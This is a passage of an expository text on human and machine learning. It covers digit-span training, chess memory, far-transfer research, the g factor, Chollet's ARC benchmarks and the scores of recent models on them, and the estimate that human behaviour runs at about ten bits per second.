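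Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, tested this explanation in several ways. When Faloon was averaging 16 digits, they gave him lists that he could not turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20%. When they gave him lists made up entirely of possible running times, it rose by more than 25%. In another test he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling a list. This would wipe out anything he was just repeating to himself, but he lost only the last group of three to five digits because the rest was already in long-term memory.

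After he had practised for three months, the experimenters switched from digits to letters, and his span dropped to about six consonants. (The 1980 paper gives about seven, and both are ordinary spans.) Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory had not grown. They thought it still held three or four units reliably, and that he had learned to depend on it less.

Other people can learn to do this. The laboratory taught Faloon's system to a second runner, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions. Knowledge of running isn't necessary. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, a young adult who learned to code digits as historical dates could recall 90 of them after 86 sessions, although the researchers chose digits that suited the code. Only a handful of people have had this kind of training, so it is hard to say how many others could do as well.

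### What chess masters remember

Chase had seen something similar in chess players a few years earlier. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, for five seconds each. The master then put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the same pieces were placed on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

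Their explanation was that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", where a beginner sees individual pieces. Someone who can hold about five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember more than 20 pieces. A random position contains hardly any familiar groups, so the master has to remember it piece by piece like anyone else.

Experts keep a small part of their advantage on random material, although textbooks went on to repeat that they lose all of it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players had remembered more of the random positions than the weakest. If skill made no difference, each experiment would be like a coin toss. Only 14 of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible outcomes of 13 tosses contain 12 or more heads, a chance of about 0.17%. The one exception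 was Chase and Simon's own study, which had only three players.

The advantage on random positions is small, though. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points to the opponent's one. Such a player recalls about five more pieces than the opponent from a real position, but only one more from a random position. Gobet and Simon think masters know so many patterns that a few turn up on a random board by luck. If so, even this small advantage comes from knowledge of chess.

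### Does mental exercise make people cleverer?

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. They had improved on these by only about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Learning to cook one pasta dish makes the next one easier, for example, but we wouldn't expect it to help with learning Latin. Psychologists now call improvement in a closely related skill near transfer, and improvement in a quite different one far transfer.

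Chess looks like a possible exception because it seems to exercise general reasoning. Sala and Gobet (2017) found in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of mental ability, which is 7 or 8 points on an IQ scale. Chess may make people cleverer, or clever people may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. To find out which, researchers have to teach chess to some children and compare them with others who did not learn it.

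Sala and Gobet pooled experiments of this kind on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The table shows the average gain in other abilities and school subjects, in standard deviations. A "passive" control group carries on as usual, while an "active" one does a different new activity.

| Training | All experiments | Against passive groups | Against active groups |
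|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The gains in the first column, where 0.34 standard deviations would be about 5 IQ points, nearly disappear in comparisons with active control groups. Children may do better on a test simply because they have had something new and exciting to do, or because they expect to improve, and an active control group gets the same boost. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, so near transfer is real.

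Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations across all the experiments. When the analysis included only experiments with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to favour positive results, the average was 0.00.

Many researchers in the field object to averaging over such different programmes. In 2019 a group of 48 argued that each kind of training should be judged separately, because one may work where another fails. Gobet and Sala reply with a textbook example of 30 simulated studies, all generated from a single true correlation of 0.33. By chance alone, the studies' correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 were statistically significant while 11 were not. Gobet and Sala found that the differences between kinds of mental training were also no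 larger than chance would produce.

They are reviewing their own analyses here, so it helps to look at other people's. *Training Willpower*, by a different team, reviews 16 meta-analyses, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. That is less bleak, but the review's definition of far transfer includes improvement on another laboratory test of self-control as well as better results at school. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a negative verdict on mental training for athletes, though it relies partly on Sala's own work. Some programme may work, but none has clearly done so in hundreds of comparisons.

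### Why abilities go together when training does not spread

The g factor makes these results puzzling, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who noticed this in children's school results in 1904, proposed that each score is partly due to something common to all the tests:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $g$ is their level on the common factor. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_i$ is the part of the score specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to $g$, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

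Suppose, with invented numbers, that vocabulary correlates 0.56 with number series and 0.48 with block puzzles, and that number series correlates 0.42 with block puzzles. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for block puzzles reproduce all three correlations, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test that $g$ accounts for, so the shares here are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. Real tests never fit this perfectly, so a computer finds the loadings that come closest. In large sets of tests, $g$ usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

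One explanation is that people differ in a capacity, such as mental speed or control of attention, that helps with every task. Height works like this in sport. Tall people have an advantage at both basketball and volleyball, so people who are good at one will tend to be good at the other, but practising basketball doesn't make people taller.

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, suggested the other explanation in 1916. He proposed that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that different tests share some of them. If there were 100 independent processes and each test used 50 at random, two tests would share about 25, and their scores would correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. A g factor would appear even though no single shared capacity produced it. Both explanations can produce exactly the same correlations, so factor analysis cannot show which is correct.

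The training results are somewhat hard to explain on Thomson's account. If practice strengthened the processes that a test uses, it should also help with every other test that uses them. The simplest explanation, which fits both accounts, is that practice mostly adds knowledge and tricks specific to one task. This is what happened with Faloon, whose knowledge of running times gave him a huge advantage with digits but none with letters, because letters can't be read as times.

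### What a year of school does

School seems to be an exception. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by 1 to 5 points. Studies that tested the same people before and after their extra schooling gave about 1 point. Studies of reforms that forced pupils to stay longer gave about 2. The largest figure, about 5, came from comparing children of nearly the same age, some of whom had had an extra year of school because their birthdays fell on the other side of the cut-off for starting.

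These gains are larger than mental training has produced, but a school year involves something like a thousand hours of varied work, while a training programme usually lasts a few dozen hours at most. Pupils also practise reading, arithmetic and vocabulary, which IQ tests partly measure. So the gains could be near transfer in many skills, with no rise in general ability.

In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tried to separate the two, using the scores of 1,091 people in Scotland who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising $g$. The study covered only one group of people, and their schooling was not randomly assigned, but the result agrees with the training experiments.

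Skills from school can also be hard to use elsewhere. In 2025 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them could work out complicated sales in their heads, but they failed at equally hard or easier sums in the abstract form used at school. Children from nearby schools who had never worked in a market did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1% of them could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right.

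### A machine made of specialists

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) uses evidence of this kind to argue that a machine made up of many specialised parts would count as generally intelligent. He is replying to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who think real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single idea that explains how gravity, sound and electrical forces weaken with distance. They think a vast collection of separate calculators would not be intelligent, however much it could do.

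Kilov answers that most human expertise would not qualify either. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. Neurologists diagnose heart cases poorly. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, experts found it harder to adapt than novices did.

People are also bad at noticing when an idea from one field would solve a problem in another. In a study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, volunteers had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim many weak rays at it from different directions. In one version, 15 volunteers first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, but only three of them found the solution. In another version, where volunteers were given a hint to use the story, 76% found at least part of the solution.

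Kilov describes human competence as an "archipelago" of separate abilities, each with its own store of patterns. He accepts that people can learn to apply an abstract idea in several fields, but thinks they usually do so by learning a lot about each one. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it would be inconsistent to deny that a machine made of millions of specialised modules is intelligent.

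The research on transfer supports his description of expertise, but he leaves out the g factor, or general mental ability. Sala and Gobet point out that it predicts how well people do at school and at work across many fields, so something affects how well a person learns in all of them.

The larger problem is that studies of experts measure skills people have already learned, so they give little evidence of how many other skills the same people could have learned. Faloon spent about 250 hours practising digits, but he would also have made progress if he had spent them on Morse code or the violin. One person can learn any of a huge number of narrow skills, though no one has time for more than a few. This capacity to learn is what matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

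A fixed collection of specialists, even a very large one, doesn't have this ability. If chess had 20 optional rule changes, such as letting pawns move sideways, and any combination were allowed, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of the game. A machine with a million specialists, one for each version, could not cover them all. Someone who knows chess can start playing any of them after a short explanation, though probably badly.

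Kilov might reply that the machine could add a new module whenever it needs one, but then the general learner would be whatever builds the specialised modules, whether a program or a team of engineers. The same is true of the adaptable system that Goldfeder and colleagues propose.

For many purposes this would not matter. A system that could diagnose eye diseases, run supply chains and read contracts better than any person would be extremely useful. It matters more for discovery, where a problem may not fit any existing module. Kilov thinks that breakthroughs are largely a matter of luck, and he cites evidence that each of a scientist's papers has about the same chance of being a hit. He compares repeated success to coin tossing, and says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which makes his point stronger. But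 luck can only help explain why some scientists succeed more often than others who know the same field. They all had to learn the field first, which a fixed set of specialist modules could not do.

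## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: how humans and machines learn new tasks

To compare how well people and machines learn, researchers need tasks that neither has practised, because a high score on a familiar task may show only good preparation. Chollet describes two ways engineers can raise a machine's skill at a task without making it better at learning: building in their own knowledge of the task, or giving the machine an enormous amount of practice. His extreme example is a program that stores every situation it has met with the right response, and in a new situation copies the response to the most similar one. With unlimited examples from any one video game, it could play that game well, but it would have no skill at the next game.

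Skill is better evidence of an ability to learn in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could have learned something else instead. AI researchers once expected this to be true of machines too. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of the field, listed the abilities people need to play chess, including planning and several kinds of learning, and hoped that work on chess programs would help explain them all. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov without most of those abilities.

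### How Chollet measures learning

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills also has a mathematical form. Each task contributes roughly

$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range. The value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task, and the skill is the level that the learner reaches.

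Chollet measures priors as the fraction by which the learner's initial knowledge could shorten the shortest program that does the task well. If the program needs 1,000 bits from scratch but only 800 with that knowledge, the priors are 200/1,000 = 0.2. He measures experience on the same scale and counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. If a quick learner has grasped everything after ten lessons, another 90 add nothing to its experience, but all 100 count for a slow learner who needs them. The difficulty is zero when the simplest program that fits the practice examples also does well on the test.

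Suppose three learners reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.5, and each is scored by dividing that difficulty by the sum of their priors and experience. Anna starts with priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.3, so she scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. Ben also starts with priors of 0.2 but needs experience of 0.8, so he scores 0.5/1.0 = 0.5. A program whose engineers built in priors of 0.9 needs experience of only 0.1, and it also scores 0.5. Although the program needed the least practice, it counts as no more intelligent than Ben because it had so little left to learn.

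These quantities depend on shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, so the formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's. Chollet therefore also built a test meant to hold priors and experience roughly equal for everyone.

### One puzzle, step by step

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a test made up of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, 3.3 on average, and then a new "before" grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the matching "after" grid.

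In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version on a single row of squares, where a dot is an empty square.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | red · · · blue | · · · red blue |
| Second example | blue · · red · | blue red · · · |
| Test | red · · · · blue | ? |

The solver first has to see the red square as a thing that moved, because the grid shows only one square going from red to empty and another going from empty to red. From the first example, the solver might guess that red moves three squares to the right, but in the second it moves two squares to the left. "Red moves until it touches blue" fits both examples, so in the test red should move four squares and stop beside blue, although neither example shows a move of four.

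Infinitely many other rules fit the two examples. One is that red moves three squares right if it starts at the left end of the row, and two squares left otherwise. Almost nobody would think of it, because people expect objects to stop when they hit something.

The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler call expectations of this kind core knowledge, a small set of assumptions that they believe people are born with. Objects hold together, do not vanish, and affect one another only by contact. Some things are agents that pursue goals. People can compare and add small numbers, and they have a basic sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside. Chollet designed ARC to require only these assumptions, so it contains no words, arrows or pictures of real things. He concedes that nobody knows the exact list of innate assumptions.

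An ARC grid can have up to 30 by 30 squares in ten colours. The solver has three attempts to choose the right size for the answer grid and get every square right. In 2019 Chollet speculated that a machine that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He said this might prove as wrong as the old hope that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities, especially if ARC had unforeseen shortcuts.

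### From still pictures to games without instructions

Machines did badly at ARC for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and awards prizes, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20%. That entry tried out huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. The best entries of 2024 instead adjusted a neural network to each puzzle while solving it, and reached 53.5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% at its most expensive setting.

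The foundation released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. Machines fell behind at first but caught up within a year. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, followed in March 2026.

| Test | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers got 97% and 98% | 20% (2020), 53.5% (competition, 2024), 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
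| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Average about 60%, but at least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (competition, 2025), 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two people in ten finished each game | 0.50% (March 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The competition entries had to run on limited computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the companies' own models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 24.03%.

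The 100% human scores reported for these tests combine the results of more than one person. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved all of them between them, but neither did so alone. On ARC-AGI-2, 100% means that at least one person solved each puzzle, and a typical person scores much lower.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still pictures with small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to act as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers tried to make the games different from each other. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

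In 2019, Chollet suggested that a better test would let people and machines interact with a task and score them by how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3 does this by counting actions. For each level, the foundation divides a typical human player's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the person gets (1/2)² = 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

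When the test came out, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Because of the squaring, a model could get 0.50% by finishing only the first level of every five-level game with about 3.65 times as many actions as the person (1/15 × (1/3.65)² ≈ 0.005), so the score does not mean that it solved one game in 200. That would still be a dismal result, because members of the public who finished a game typically took about eight minutes to complete all its levels.

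### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set of games, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness shows the model the current picture, sends the model's move to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can see on its next turn.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down, so Astra loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and compresses long histories so that they still fit in its context window.

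Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar finding for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history.

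Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one by TNW, which later pointed out the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high.

The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models from different companies. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter result seems fairer, since the human testers could remember their thinking from a minute earlier. In that harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration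 than people, even in games they finished.

Efficiency here means using few actions, regardless of cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that companies' models had, by accident or design, effectively practised for the first two versions of the test. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are ARC's colour codes, although the test had given it only the numbers and had never mentioned ARC. A company could have a model invent similar puzzles, check its answers automatically and train on the successes, millions of times over. The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games harder than the public ones and quite different from them.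 It does not say whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, so some of the improvement may be skill that OpenAI "bought", in Chollet's sense.

### Hiding the ladders and the key

People also bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions with the same layout and solution but some of the clues hidden. They recruited a different group of 120 people online for each version and asked them to finish as fast as they could, but didn't explain the goal.

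| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of pictures | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised space, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
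| Coloured blocks everywhere, so that no object stands out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version the players wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the 20-minute average may well understate how hard the game was. In an even harder version, the researchers also reversed gravity and shuffled the keys. They struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

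The researchers also gave a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error. Forty people finished this game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty, who played a disguised version, took two minutes and about 6,500 actions. The program needed about 4 million actions for either version. It needed more, nearly twice as many, only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

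The disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times fewer actions to about 600 times fewer, so people were still far more efficient after losing many of their clues. They may learn better in general, or they may still have had other priors, such as expecting things to fall and the left arrow key to move a character left. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a large part of human speed at video games depends on the games being designed for people.

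Prior assumptions can also mislead people. In another small game, the researchers put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Short tours and long ones

In the travelling salesperson problem, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. Ten points allow 181,440 different tours, and 20 points allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Computer scientists know of no method that finds the shortest tour quickly in every case. Yet according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025), people looking at up to 120 points draw tours within 10% of the shortest possible length, and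 the time they take grows only in proportion to the number of points. The proposed explanation is that people see clusters of points, find a short path within each, and then join the paths.

Untrained adults reliably beat simple rules at finding short tours through up to 60 points. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, reasoned that if this skill were a general talent for spatial problems, people should be just as good at finding the longest tour. In two experiments people were significantly worse at it, and the farthest-point rule from Chollet's example beat them.

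A computer that checks every tour can use the same method to find the shortest tour and the longest. Suppose a map has ten points, all less than 100 km apart, and the computer replaces each distance *d* with 100 − *d*. Every tour has ten legs, so a tour of length *L* now has length 1,000 − *L*, and the shortest tour with the new distances is the longest with the old ones. People can't use this trick by eye, because the shortest tour looks like an outline, joining neighbouring points without crossing itself, while a long tour is a tangle of crossing lines.

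Chronicle and colleagues take the result as a sign of a specific, inborn ability to find short routes. The result could also come from practice, because people look for short routes every day and almost never for long ones. Either way, people who solve one problem very well can be poor at a mathematically almost identical one.

### Games that no person could finish

The designers of ARC wanted a test of human-like generality and deliberately limited its scope. They based every game on core knowledge and included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it had finished it. Of the 414 candidate games that people tried, 135 made it into the test, though some were left out for reasons other than difficulty.

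So Astra's 99.9% shows that it can learn new games of a kind that people can learn, usually in fewer moves than people need. Neither this score nor the 0.50% of March 2026 is evidence about tasks that people cannot learn, because the designers had removed any such games. A machine without human priors could fail every ARC game and still be very good at finding patterns in data that mean nothing to a person, like the hidden structure that LeCun imagines in the movements of gas molecules.

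Astra probably shares many human priors, because OpenAI trained it largely on human writing. Its notes from the games suggest this too. Astra recorded where the player was, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying something, as a person would, though in a compressed notation of its own.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack. Showing that a machine was more general than people would require tasks that people had seriously tried and failed to learn, and a way to check the machine's answers. An important unsolved scientific problem can meet both conditions.

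### Is general intelligence already here?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that present AI systems already have general intelligence. In the passages quoted by Daily Nous, they use a common informal definition, by which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains, and the four think it would be unfair to ask more of machines. They add that present language models can discuss nearly any subject and match experts in some, which is more than anyone requires of a person before calling them intelligent.

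One objection is that language models "hallucinate", or confidently make false statements. Chen and his co-authors reply that people also have false memories and fall for illusions. The models' uneven performance is a harder problem for their claim about "almost all" cognitive tasks. Only weeks after their comment appeared, the best models scored at most 0.50% on games that ordinary people can learn in minutes. Astra has since done well enough on these games that they no longer count against the claim, as earlier models did on the first two versions of ARC. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. So far the foundation has come up with such tasks each time, and it is already planning the next test.

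In a discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. He argued that a big enough table of ready-made answers could hold any typed conversation, but only its makers would be intelligent. When a person and a machine behave the same way, he argues, what we know about how each came to do so is relevant evidence, not bias. His table works much like Chollet's program that copies stored responses. Private games partly answer both objections, because a table can't contain the answers to a game its makers have never seen. This is why it matters whether a company has trained its model on very similar games.

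Chen and his co-authors disagree with Chollet most directly about learning. Critics point out that language models need far more text than a child needs speech. Chen's group replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but we would expect the faster learner to do better at a new game, which has more to do with generality. On Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent, provided both started with similar knowledge.

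Another objection is that models keep little of what they learn after deployment. Companies usually stop changing a model's inner settings before they release it, so whatever it works out later exists only in its notes and recent history, which in ARC-AGI-3 last for one game. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares this with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, in which people cannot form new lasting memories, and he does not think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. But it would prevent a lot of learning. Faloon reached 79 digits only because his practice sessions built on one another over more than 200 hours, and learning a profession takes far longer. Good notes might make up for some of this, as they did for Astra in the Standard harness, but a game that people finish in about eight minutes is too short to show whether notes could do the same over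 months of work.

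## Ten bits per second: how much information one person can use

People can learn an unfamiliar game in minutes, yet they use information slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, December 2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses collect about a billion bits per second. If so, a person uses only about one in every hundred million bits, and a machine might find patterns in the rest.

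### Typists, cubes and packs of cards

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can pick out one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and 20 can pick out one of about a million. An answer that was almost certain beforehand contains much less than a bit. In English, for example, a "u" after a "q" gives the reader almost no information.

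Zheng and Meister's main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. They count five characters to a word. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, an estimate that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. So the typist's rate is

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}.$$

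In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister described this as choosing among roughly 1,000 strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that separate looking from moving. In 2023 Tommy Cherry solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds spent inspecting it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits during the inspection, or 11.8 bits per second. The 2018 record holder for memorising the order of a shuffled pack of cards took 12.74 seconds. There are about 2²²⁶ possible orders, which gives 17.7 bits per second. The card player had to remember the order until five minutes after he first saw the pack, so the short time Cherry had to remember his cube doesn't explain why their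 rates were similar.

Some of their other figures are higher, at 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects at a glance, and 39 for speech, though the speech figure is less fully corrected for predictability than their typing figure. "About 10" therefore covers a range from roughly 5 to 50, but this spread matters little compared with a billion bits per second.

The figure of a billion bits per second is less certain. Zheng and Meister take one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, to transmit up to 270 bits per second, and multiply this by the eye's six million cones to get 1.6 billion. This is the most the cones could transmit, and much of it can be redundant, since a clear blue sky gives millions of them almost the same signal. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, cite recordings from guinea pig eyes which, scaled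 up to the human optic nerve, give about 10 million bits per second. By that estimate, people still use only one bit in a million.

### Two gigabytes in a lifetime

At 10 bits per second, someone who is awake for 16 hours uses 576,000 bits a day, or about 210 million a year. Over 80 years that comes to about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate less than 4 gigabytes even for a person who lives to 100 and never sleeps.

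Scientific data quickly exceed what one person can take in. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four chemical letters, so it takes two bits to specify each base and 6 billion to specify them all. At ten bits per second, taking in one genome would require about 29 years of waking life. UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced the genomes of about half a million volunteers, and taking in all of them would require 14 million years. Most of that reading would be repetition, because people's genomes are nearly identical, but each person still differs from a standard reference genome at four or five million sites.

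Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read. Many companies no longer publish how much, but Meta reported that it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. A person reading 16 hours a day at 238 words a minute, which Xie and Alanwar give as a typical adult speed, would need about 135,000 years to read that much.

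### What the estimate leaves out

The rate includes only choices that matter to the task. In the typist example from *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder, or blinking, does not.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries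 most of a person's information.

A rough calculation shows how many bits per second movement could add. Paradromics, a brain implant company with an interest in high data rates, counts 14 major groups of joints in the body. If, to use invented numbers, each group can take 32 distinguishable positions (5 bits) and the brain sets them all ten times a second, the total is 14 × 5 × 10 = 700 bits per second. The true figure would be lower because joints move together in predictable ways, but it could easily exceed 10.

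An estimate of everything the brain does should include movement. Movement matters much less for how much evidence a scientist can weigh, because someone who keeps their balance while reading a table of results doesn't learn any more from it. Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Unconscious learning is a more serious problem for the estimate. An experienced radiologist may notice that something is wrong with a scan before being able to say what, and this skill could rest on details the radiologist never consciously took in. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a 40-degree range instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains had fully adapted, they would have learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Meister says in *The Remarkably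 Slow Speed of Thought*, in Neith, that he would like to find someone who had learned much faster unconsciously, but knows of no example.

The kittens are a weak test, though. The range of angles in a scene is one of the simplest things a visual system could learn about it, and learning to tell thousands of faces apart must take much more than 2 bits. Zheng and Meister's estimate is well supported for what people can deliberately take in and report, but nobody has measured how much people learn without noticing.

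### Four things at a time

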